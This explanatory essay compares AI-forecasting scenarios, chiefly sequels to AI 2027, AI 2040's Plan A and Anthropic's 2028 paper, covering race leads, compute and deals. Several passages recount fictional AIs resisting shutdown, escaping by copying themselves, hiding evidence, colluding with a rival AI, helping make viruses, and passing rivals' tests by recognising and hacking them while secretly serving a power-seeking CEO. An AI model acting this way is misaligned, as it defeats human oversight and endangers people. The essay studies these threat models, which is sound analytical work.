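The AI Futures Project has published two sequels to AI 2027 that change OpenBrain's competitors and who controls its AIs. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) cuts OpenBrain's lead over its two main American rivals to one month. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) keeps a lead of several months and gives OpenBrain a chief executive who wants to rule. Veld and Kastner wrote them on MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with help from the AI 2027 team.

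### Why one month

At the start of 2026, Veld saw several American companies competing for first place and expected this to continue through 2027. A month later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months, compared with 3 to 9 months in their AI 2027 scenario. Veld's one-month lead is in the middle of the newer range.

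The new range is a judgement, and Lifland and Kokotajlo don't explain how they reached it or name the leader. One reader objected that no company is in the lead any more, because each is ahead at different things. In Veld's story, too, Elaris Labs makes the most reliable assistant, NeuroMorph the best coder and OpenBrain the best researcher. The one-month gap is in AI research ability, which matters most in a story where AIs build better AIs.

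Veld's other main change is that Agent-4 resists being shut down. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", which Kokotajlo now considers a flaw. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. He keeps AI 2027's dates and its fast takeoff.

Veld thinks that much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035. That is doubtful, because his story depends heavily on America's compute advantage, and AI 2027 forecast that the American lead over China would be close to zero by 2030 if export controls stayed weak. A critique of the story in *StanislavKrym's Shortform* also argues that slower AI progress would probably favour China, and that a war over Taiwan might come first.

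### How China gets ahead

| Date in 2027 | Leader | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | OpenBrain | Elaris and NeuroMorph are 1 month behind. DeepCent is more than 6 months behind until it steals Agent-2 |
| July and August | OpenBrain | Elaris and NeuroMorph are falling further behind |
| Early November | DeepCent | The United States is behind China for the first time |
| December | Elaris, now merged with its rivals | The United States is "narrowly" ahead |

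Veld gives leads in months only for the start of the year. After that, readers have to rely on his descriptions and on the diagrams in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, where AIs that speed up research more appear larger.

OpenBrain gains its one-month lead by using Agent-2 in its own research before the model is fully trained. At this point, Elaris and NeuroMorph are still more than five months ahead of China. DeepCent then steals Agent-2 and turns it into Deep-1.

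Over the summer, OpenBrain pulls away from its American rivals largely because they are more careful. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph both switch to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in numbers that people can't read. Elaris sticks to readable text because it finds that neuralese makes bad behaviour harder to catch, but readable text is so inefficient that Elaris falls behind despite its compute advantage. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph takes the model off the market and raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain.

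Elaris eventually uses NeuroMorph's research on reading a model's internal workings to train a neuralese model, Elara-3, without the bad behaviour. The two companies' chief executives discuss merging to reach superintelligence before OpenBrain, and they agree to do so in October, after a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined company, which keeps the Elaris name.

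By then, Agent-4 has arranged its escape. It helps run OpenBrain's security, so it lets the next Chinese theft succeed and hides the evidence. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two AIs agree to cooperate. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 becomes nearly as capable as Agent-4 within weeks, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

Meanwhile, the American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. The results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The president orders OpenBrain to shut it down, which leaves China in the lead.

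China needed both the second theft and the shutdown of Agent-4 to take the lead. Deep-2 is slightly weaker than Agent-4, so the United States would still have been ahead if OpenBrain had kept using Agent-4. Without the second theft, DeepCent would have had only Deep-1. Veld told a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog that Deep-1 would almost certainly have lost to the leading American model, whichever company built it, because compute is "the primary determinant of AI progress" once AIs do most of the research.

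In November, the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, where more than 300,000 automated researchers improve Elara-3. The US compute advantage lets them regain the country's lead in about a month, even though Elaris now devotes a fifth of its compute to alignment and control.

### A narrow lead buys a quarter of space

DeepCent also stops running Agent-4, fearing sabotage, but Agent-4 has already copied itself to computers around the world. On 5 November it publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. The United States offers to share 15% of its compute among countries that don't use Agent-4. It also gives its closest allies a vote on any decision that might bring it a decisive strategic advantage.

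By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have access to weapons in many countries, and Agent-4 is helping terrorists make viruses. In the story, the two AIs estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world, which isn't Veld's own forecast.

In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris datacenter, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the other 25% for the United States and its allies. The two misaligned AIs also leave Earth alone. The public part of the deal is an arms control treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute for a few months. A new AI, called Consensus-1 as in AI 2027, then enforces both the treaty and the secret division of space. Authoritarian governments later fall, and countries join a world government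 led by the United States.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect to fail 90% of the time if they fight, yet they get three quarters of space. If they cared only about their average share, they would accept anything above 10%. Veld explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, prefers a small but certain share to the risk of losing everything. StanislavKrym thought the split needed a fuller explanation and argued that humanity and Deep-2 should get half each if each could destroy the other and Agent-4 played no part.

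*AI 2027 Thoughts*, a review of the original scenario, lists among the scenario's pessimistic assumptions that a fairly small lead is enough for a group to conquer the world. In Veld's story, the United States has the best AI and far more compute than anyone else, but its lead isn't enough because it can't disarm the other side in time.

Veld gives no odds for this ending. In a footnote, he writes that the deal could also have collapsed, leading to an attempted AI takeover and a world war, and that he finds it hard to say which outcome is more likely. He had the deal hold largely because that version was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but said similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world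 war might have broken out.

### How much the smaller lead explains

Veld changed several assumptions at once, so comparing his story with AI 2027 can't isolate the effect of the smaller lead. We can still ask which events depend on that lead.

The close race matters mainly because it gives the government an alternative to Agent-4. Elara-3 is good enough to test Agent-4 and then replace it. Veld argues that having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one will succeed at alignment, but also that at least one will build a dangerously misaligned AI. He is uncertain about the overall effect. He admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than most of the AI 2027 team.

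A close race also pushes companies to release powerful models sooner, since they need the revenue. In the story, the early releases lead to job losses and the hospital deaths, which make the public and the government more willing to act when they learn about Agent-4. One reader replied that people would soon forget four deaths and guessed that it would take about 10,000 to change their attitude. Veld agreed that people might not care until it was too late.

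Veld's story gives little weight to the most obvious danger of a close race, that companies neglect safety to keep up. His reason is that OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in AI 2027. The story therefore shows more of the benefits of a close race than of the harms.

China's brief lead and the division of space depend mainly on Agent-4's resistance, and OpenBrain's smaller lead seems to help the United States in this story. China could have stolen Agent-4 just as easily if OpenBrain had been nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the United States would then have had no Elara-3 to fall back on and would probably have had to accept a worse deal. If the race had been close but Agent-4 had given up quietly, Elara-3 would probably have stayed ahead of Deep-1, and the United States would have had much less reason to give away three quarters of space.

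Veld was surprised that his ending was so similar to AI 2027's slowdown ending. He had tried one version without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, but both had problems. He doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or only a lack of imagination, since he took the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027.

### A chief executive with a lead of three to six months

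Kastner's story also uses AI 2027's dates and speeds, but assumes that alignment is solved in time. It assumes too that nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has, that one company and one country have a "commanding lead", and that the company's chief executive is hungry for power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions, since it is hard to see how developers could give an AI the right goals without being able to tell what its goals are.

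In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will soon push him aside. He has access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. In August, he pretends to be investigating spies and persuades a few employees to give him the access he needs to disable the company's monitoring. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain OpenBrain's AIs to be secretly loyal to him. Agent-4 inherits this loyalty and passes it on to Agent-5. The president later puts a committee in charge of OpenBrain, but by then the AIs secretly answer only to the chief executive, who is one of the committee's members.

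In early 2028, OpenBrain is 3 to 6 months ahead of its American rivals. Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to merge all the American projects under OpenBrain. The other companies' chief executives are suspicious and insist that their own AIs examine Agent-5, but it recognises the tests and passes them. It also quietly promotes OpenBrain's chief executive on social media and sabotages his opponents. After the 2028 election he becomes an adviser to the new president and eventually holds the real power, much as Japan's shoguns did under the emperor.

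China has a weaker superintelligence of its own, and the two sides divide Earth and space between them. The chief executive controls only the American part, so he falls short of dominance in the strict sense. A footnote suggests he would be more likely to take over the whole world if Agent-5 were much more powerful than the Chinese AI and defence weren't much easier than attack.

Members of the AI Futures Project gave estimates ranging from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AIs don't take over themselves. For someone who gives an AI takeover a 50% chance, the overall chance of a chief executive becoming dictator this way is 1–10%. These estimates cover every way a chief executive might do it, and would be higher if they included takeovers by small groups. Kastner says this story is one of a few that seem roughly equally likely to him.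 He thinks such a takeover is less likely if alignment is so hard that the government has to organise a slowdown, because officials would then be watching the company closely.

Commenters under *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* disagreed about whether such subtle manipulation would be enough. One thought it could increase the odds of success at most tenfold, raising a 1% chance to about 9%. After learning that AI 2027 rates Agent-5 as wildly superhuman at politics, the same commenter decided that the plan would more likely than not succeed with such abilities. On that view, an AI's political skill matters more than whether its owner is three or six months ahead.

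### What a close rival can prevent

In both stories, a rival's AI examines the leader's. Elara-3 finds enough evidence for the president to shut down Agent-4, but the AIs that examine Agent-5 find nothing. The size of the lead is probably part of the reason. At AI 2027's multiplier of 4 for March 2027, Veld's initial one-month lead equals four months of ordinary algorithmic research. Kastner's lead of 3 to 6 months in 2028 equals 12.5 to 25 years of it, even at the multiplier of 50 that OpenBrain reaches with Agent-4 in September 2027.

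But the conditions also differ. Elara-3 tests isolated copies of Agent-4, and officials have already seen the leaked evidence. Agent-5 is a generation more advanced than Agent-4, controls the datacenters it runs on and can hack the tests.

A close rival can expose a dangerous AI, but it does not keep power divided for long in either story. In both, the president merges the American projects, and a committee oversees the merged project. OpenBrain absorbs its rivals in Kastner's story, while Elaris absorbs OpenBrain in Veld's. The smaller lead mainly changes which company and which AI end up with the compute.

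It wouldn't necessarily stop a chief executive either. If the head of Elaris had secretly made Elara-3 loyal to himself, the merger would have given him most of America's compute even though his company started the year in second place. Agent-4 might have discovered the plot when it tested Elara-3, but officials had good reason not to believe Agent-4.

Kastner assumes a takeover is harder when several companies are close together. His story doesn't test this, because OpenBrain is always well ahead. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked for a version with two or three equally capable companies, where only one or two have power-hungry leaders. The team's range of 2–20% isn't broken down by size of lead, so it can't show how much safer such a race would be.

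## AI 2040: a scenario that gives up the lead on purpose

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next large scenario after *AI 2027*, came out in July 2026. Veld's and Kastner's stories both merge America's AI projects into one, but in *AI 2040* the United States makes a deal with China, opens up its companies' research and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, about ten years later than it otherwise would.

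The authors call this course Plan A. Thomas Larsen led the work, and his five co-authors include Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo. They describe Plan A as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but they do predict what would happen if governments adopted it. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors assume America acts wisely, while other countries have to behave believably. The authors are therefore recommending that America offer a deal and predicting that China would accept it.

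### The race without a deal

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario in a blog post of the same name, where they wrote that without decisive action by both governments, superintelligence would have arrived "in 2030, to be precise". The scenario's racing branch is slightly slower, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto's (2026) guide to the scenario and its supplements. In that branch, AI automates coding in early 2030 and makes software research 5 times faster than today. The speedup reaches 25 times in mid-2030 and 2,000 times late in the year, and superintelligence follows in early 2031.

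In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2030. When the project began, Larsen thought there was a roughly even chance that progress would be at least that fast. Kokotajlo expected it sooner, and in July 2026 his median forecast for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

AI 2027 put OpenBrain 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals, but AI 2040 no longer predicts that the winner of the race will have "much of a lead". It still says that if the AIs are aligned, a tiny group could control the world's only superintelligences "for some months". In the racing branch, software research reaches 250 times today's pace in late 2030. At that speed, one month of research equals about 21 years at today's pace.

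### How the deal removes the lead

In the story, the president proposes cooperation in 2029 and China accepts. China's leaders fear losing control of AI and are also losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor", as Alexander points out.

The two governments begin by finding the chips. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them, and within a year inspectors account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute. Meanwhile, both countries stop training new models but keep running existing ones. Most other countries then join the agreement.

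Research restarts in 2030, and companies have to publish almost all of it, though they can keep model weights and customer conversations private. Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a slower pace and public research would let other companies and countries catch up. In 2035, AI matches top human experts in every field. Companies then stop making it more capable until 2040 while they work on alignment.

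The countries also agree that the United States will get 35% of compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. The United States would then have 1.75 times as much compute as China, down from about five times in the team's estimate for 2024. World compute grows from about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 to 60 billion in 2034, or roughly threefold a year. At that rate, the remaining US advantage equals about six months of growth. It wouldn't become a lead in capability, because both countries raise the limit on AI capability at the same time.

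If the deal broke down, Kokotajlo expects that companies would use the new compute to resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much as before, so it would be faster than the one they had stopped. AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in response. China builds its new datacenters in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily attack them. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese datacenters, and China would destroy them first. America would likewise destroy its datacenters in Mongolia before China could seize them. A co-author of an earlier proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", complained that the scenario didn't credit it, and the team promised to add a citation.

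The destruction would return compute to roughly its level before the deal but wouldn't restore America's lead, because companies everywhere would still have the published algorithms. One reader asked whether the United States would have used up its entire lead by then. The AI Futures Project replied that by 2040 better technology would have ruled out a secret Chinese project. That reply addresses cheating, but American companies would still lose their lead over foreign ones, as the authors intend.

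### How large a secret project could be

The estimates of how much compute China could hide are easy to confuse because they measure different things.

| What the figure describes | Hidden compute |
|---|---|
| The most that either country could be hiding by the end of 2029, in the story | About 1% of the world's |
| What China could divert without giving the United States clear evidence | 0.1–1.4% (80% interval) |
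| Median size of a Chinese secret project, before allowing for detection | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
| The secret project in one branch of the story | About 500,000 H100-equivalents |
| Existing chips that inspectors can't trace, according to Alexander | 1.5% |

The second row covers a case in which both governments act competently and China starts a year before the deal. It comes from the team's supplement on covert projects, which commenters quote under *Additional Research for Plan A*, a post listing open questions about the plan. According to the post, many team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

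Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The secret project in the scenario therefore needs fewer chips than smugglers had probably already brought in. But many of those chips may be in ordinary commercial datacenters, where inspectors could find them.

The same reader who asked about the lead calculated that the story's secret project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader was baffled that China would need more than ten years to do what the racing branch does in one. The AI Futures Project replied that compute largely determines the speed of progress, and that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins, half of which companies use for AI research. The secret project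 would have 1/200 as much compute as those companies use for research.

The public projects match top experts in 2035, and the secret one reaches that level about eight years later. The secret project becomes dangerous because the public projects pause once they reach that level. They resume in 2040, but according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of Kokotajlo's podcast interview, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. On these dates, the pause could last about four years past 2040 before a secret project overtook everyone else.

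A bigger secret project would have a better chance. If cutting compute to a tenth slows research to 40% of its usual speed, as AI 2027's takeoff supplement assumes, then tripling a project's compute makes its research about 1.5 times faster. A median-sized project, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would then need about 9 years from 2030 instead of 14, and would finish before the public projects resumed.

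That calculation is rough, and Alexander reports that the team expects a decisive strategic advantage to take more than a decade even with 1.5% of the world's compute. The team also thinks the United States would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents. But the margin depends heavily on the project's size, and the project in the story is a third of the median size.

Public research helps secret projects too, since they can read it. AI 2040 therefore calls for AI to improve mainly through more compute, which a secret project can't copy. It also predicts that companies will invest less in algorithms they have to publish. Dean later conceded on a podcast that this incentive wouldn't slow algorithms enough and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

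A secret project might also discover a much more efficient kind of AI. According to a reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, such leaps have been rare at levels of compute far below the frontier. In the story, the deal begins about a year before AI automates coding. In the comments on *Additional Research for Plan A*, its author warns that secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after coding was automated.

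### How long the deal might last

Lifland estimates a roughly 35–40% risk that the deal dissolves or becomes largely ineffective within five years, and says this figure is very uncertain. If the risk stayed the same for the next five years, the chance of failure over ten years would be 58–64%. Plan A needs about ten years to reach superintelligence, so on these figures the deal would probably fail first. Lifland guesses that better AI would help stabilise the deal, which would lower the risk over time.

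Alexander's precedents have a mixed record. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted decades, but the two countries stopped cooperating in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

The risk of collapse is also AI 2040's main argument against Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier AI development. AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might even be better than Plan A. But it expects a halt to break down within a decade or so, and companies would then resume the race with less alignment work done. Under Plan A, human-level AIs would at least do several years of research before any breakdown.

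The researcher Tom Davidson calls the compute that Plan A builds up "dry tinder", because companies could quickly switch it to dangerous research if the rules failed. In the scenario, the world has 300 times as much compute in 2034 as in 2029. One alternative is to restrict compute and let algorithms improve. A commenter on the scenario who supports this approach thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years on its own, and a team member called it one of about five plans that might compete with Plan A.

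### The odds under each plan

In a supplement comparing the plans, Lifland estimates what would happen if the United States attempted each one from early 2029. Takeoff here means the time from automated coding to AI that could take over the world. The last column shows the range of probabilities that five of the authors give to each plan happening. Hamamoto reports all of these figures.

| Plan | What happens to the lead | Takeoff | No AI takeover | Great future | Chance of the plan |
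|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States gives it up in a deal | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages China to widen it, then spends it on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | American regulation uses some of it for safety | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company uses some of it for safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

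Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C and D. Plan S isn't in the table. The authors disagree most about plans without a deal. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D, while Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives 55%. Under Plan A, the authors' estimates are all between 70% and 81%.

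These estimates are the closest the team has come to giving odds for AI 2027's endings. AI 2040 refers readers to the race ending to see how Plan D continues, and to the slowdown ending for Plan C. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 30% chance of happening and a 90% chance of ending in an AI takeover if it does, so the chance of both is 27%. Greenblatt gives Plan D a 28% chance, and his estimates put the chance of both at about 13%. Lifland's figures of 25% and 75% give 19%. Even on Kokotajlo's estimates, the main storyline of AI 2027 is much less likely than an AI takeover by any route.

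Lifland's estimates have no separate column for concentration of power. Under Plan A, they leave a 30% chance that humans avoid an AI takeover but don't get a great future. That could mean rule by a few people, a world war or something less dramatic. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, 58% of the futures without a takeover are great under Plan A, compared with 40% under Plan D. Most of Plan A's advantage therefore comes from preventing a takeover. Lifland credits Plan A with a million researcher-years of safety work before AI could take over, and Plan D with 200.

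Combining the midpoints of the ranges for the plans' chances and Lifland's takeover odds gives about a 61% chance of a takeover, assuming that one of the five plans happens. This estimate mixes several people's views, so it isn't any author's forecast. Political success that moved 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the chance of a takeover by only about 5 points.

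Rodriguez and Cox report slightly different figures from the team, giving Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening and citing Kokotajlo's estimate of a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. That estimate is lower than the authors' 19–30% chance of an AI takeover under Plan A, but the two are compatible if some takeovers aren't total catastrophes.

### Did AI 2027 predict extinction or concentration of power?

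Near its start, *AI 2040* describes the race to build smarter-than-human AI and refers back to *AI 2027*, where "we predicted that this would result in either extinction or irreversible concentration of power."

This is a reasonable summary of the two endings, but it is stronger than the forecast in AI 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues said they were "highly uncertain, of course" when they introduced that scenario. The concentration of power in the slowdown ending may be reversible, since the committee may yet give way. Many of them also gave extinction only about even odds after an AI takeover. A takeover that spared people would fit the later statement only if "concentration of power" includes power held by AIs.

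The newer odds don't support such a strict choice either. Lifland gives a great future a 10% chance under Plan D and 20% under Plan C. Alexander words the choice more carefully, calling "oligarchy or extinction" the likely outcome of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs.

### Would either country agree?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would refuse the terms that would attract China. Those terms give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. Inspectors' ability to count chips doesn't settle how much power each country should have.

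In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI blogger Zvi discusses a similar objection from a critic who thinks China might accept equality but never permanent American superiority. If the critic is right, Zvi thinks there are probably no terms both sides would accept, although a crisis could change that. Before Covid, for example, few people would have expected governments to close most businesses and hand out trillions of dollars.

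Another reader pointed out that a deal could be good for China but bad for its leaders, because it would make ordinary citizens richer while reducing the leaders' power. The scenario distinguishes between the interests of America's president, Congress and companies, but mostly treats China as a single actor. Someone replied that China's leaders could lose their power or even their lives if China lost the race.

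The authors largely accept that a deal is unlikely, as their odds show. Kokotajlo defends the proposal by arguing that people should recommend what would be good even if their audience probably won't listen. He compares the deal to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which coordinated constantly without fully trusting each other. He also argues that AI gives a leader more reason to hold back than nuclear weapons did, because a country's own AIs might turn on it.

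Since publication, Kokotajlo has come to favour regulating American companies first and then inviting China to do the same. One of the team's proposals would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The team argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, which learns from American models and ideas. If that is right, America could slow down for longer than AI 2027's slowdown ending suggests, because DeepCent doesn't slow down in that ending.

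### Would cheating pay?

One commenter argued that each country would always gain power by secretly building a better AI than the deal allowed. Fear of AI might lead the two countries to agree on a lower limit, but each would still want to exceed it. Another commenter replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. AI 2040 relies less on honour. It aims for inspectors to find nearly all the chips, and for the remaining ones to be too few to win with before the deal has served its purpose.

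Companies bending the rules may be a bigger problem than open cheating. A commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI seem slightly smarter. Regulators in other countries notice, but they are busy with complaints about bias, persuasion and a datacenter that harms fish. By the time they act, European and American companies have copied the method. The commenter expected such rules to slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and thought companies willing to bend them would come out ahead. If so, leads would return even without secret datacenters.

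### Which parts are forecasts?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts of Plan A are goals and which are there for realism. In response, Larsen pointed to a supplement that lists the assumptions and marks the aspirational ones. Zvi argued in Plan A's defence that any story has to follow one path and combine hopes with realism.

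AI 2040 recommends the ten-year delay and forecasts the growth in compute that would follow. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts the economic forecast behind that growth, in which the American economy expands by about 50% in 2032. Slower growth would leave less compute to compete over if the deal collapsed, but chips that China hid in 2029 would remain a larger share of the world's total.

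## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

*AI 2040* recommends that the United States give up its lead over China in exchange for a deal. Two months before it came out, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had recommended extending that lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". America and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead of China in one scenario, and China is close behind in the other.

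The paper came out on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating export controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. It argues for particular policies, and its two scenarios illustrate what might happen with and without them. Neither scenario has a sequence of dated events, so they are closer to snapshots than to the month-by-month story in AI 2027.

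### The gap in each future

| | Washington tightens its policies | Washington doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | 12–24 months and growing | "Only a few months" |
| Chips | Smuggling and renting chips abroad become much harder for China | China buys chips under licence, smuggles them and rents them abroad |
| World market | Chinese AI companies compete only in a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba datacenters spread, especially in poorer countries |
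| Hacking | Democracies get better at keeping China out of their systems | China gains more access to critical infrastructure |

In the introduction, Anthropic describes the second future as one where China catches up with America and even overtakes it, but in the scenario itself, Chinese models remain slightly worse. China gains its advantage by using them more widely in its economy and armed forces.

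Anthropic estimated that America led by "at least several months" in May 2026, and called such estimates uncertain. The gap in the second scenario is therefore about the same as the 2026 lead, or a little smaller. The first scenario requires a much bigger change, because in it China doesn't match America's 2028 breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030.

Suppose China was six months behind in May 2026, so its best models matched America's from November 2025. If America's lead grew to one year, China would match America's May 2028 models in May 2029. It would have taken 36 months to make the progress that took America 30, a modest slowdown to 83% of America's pace. If the lead grew to two years, China would have taken 48 months, a severe slowdown to about 63% of America's pace, lasting four years.

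Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls could cause such a slowdown. It wants more money for enforcement, tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, and an end to Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign datacenters. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in Southeast Asia, which the controls didn't prevent because they covered chip sales but not rentals. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that controls now extend to remote cloud computing, and a rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for some of it.

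The second policy is to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It wants Congress to make clear that this kind of distillation is illegal and to help American labs share information about it. Limiting China's access to chips would also help, since distillation takes compute.

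Finally, Anthropic wants the government to promote American AI abroad. It fears that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply elsewhere.

### Where the compute figures come from

Anthropic writes that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit* by McGuire, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company might make by the processing power of each chip.

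The calculation assumes that Huawei will make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, while Nvidia will make 6.75 million and then about 10 million. Huawei would make about 40% as many chips as Nvidia in 2027, so most of the gap comes from each Huawei chip being weaker. These assumptions are generous to Huawei. Under McGuire's more moderate assumptions, its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

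The ratio is still a poor guide to how much compute Chinese labs can use, because it compares one year's output from two companies. It leaves out chips that China already has, rents abroad or smuggles in. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. On the American side, it omits chips that Google and Amazon design but includes Nvidia chips that go to other countries.

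Anthropic also cites "one study" for the claim that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened its restrictions. The study is probably *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The paper estimates how much compute each country would add in 2026, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip. In this estimate, American chip companies produce 6.89 million and Chinese companies 167,000. American customers get three-quarters of the American chips that don't go to China.

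- With no exports and no smuggling, America adds 0.75 × 6,890,000 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31 times as much as China.
- If smugglers take 4% of American output, China gets another 276,000. America then adds 0.75 × 6,614,000 ÷ 443,000 ≈ 11.2 times as much.

The second result rises to 11.7 if chipmakers can replace the smuggled chips. The figure of 11 describes an export ban that smugglers partly evade. In the calculation with smuggling, smuggled chips supply about 62% of China's new compute, more than its own factories do. If enforcement works as well as in Anthropic's first scenario, America's advantage in new chips should be larger.

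Legal sales would shrink the advantage further. In December 2025, the Trump administration decided to allow exports of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that with unrestricted sales, America would add only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much compute as China in 2026. The administration then set limits, and according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that selling the maximum of 890,000 chips would still raise China's processing power more than 250% above its projected level for 2026. American policy therefore already partly matched the second scenario when Anthropic published its paper.

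### From eleven times the compute to 12 to 24 months

Anthropic doesn't show how it gets from a compute ratio to a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that this advantage will grow as AI does more of the research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar loop in which more chips lead to better products, more revenue and then more chips. Neither estimates how fast such a loop would lengthen the lead.

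A rough conversion gives a similar answer. Suppose America starts 2026 with five times China's compute, increases its total 2.25-fold a year, and adds 11 times as much compute as China each year. By the start of 2028, it would have about nine times China's compute. If each country's best lab has the same share of its country's compute, the American lab would be about 21 months ahead at AI 2027's growth rates, or about 11 months ahead if the labs share their algorithms. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb that ten times the compute is worth one to two years also fits Anthropic's range.

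However, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a tenfold ratio reliably produced a lead of one to two years, Anthropic should already have had such a lead over both labs.

Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close by distilling American models and obtaining restricted chips. Its forecast therefore depends on how many months these shortcuts save, which Anthropic doesn't estimate. If the shortcuts explain most of China's progress, stopping them could give American labs a lead of a year or more, but it would achieve much less if Chinese labs keep up mainly through talent and published research.

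AI 2027's lead of 3 to 6 months is shorter partly because its team expected China to pool its chips in one project and to keep smuggling chips about as successfully as before. Anthropic doesn't consider such a project, which could shorten the lead even if export controls worked.

### No finish line and no odds

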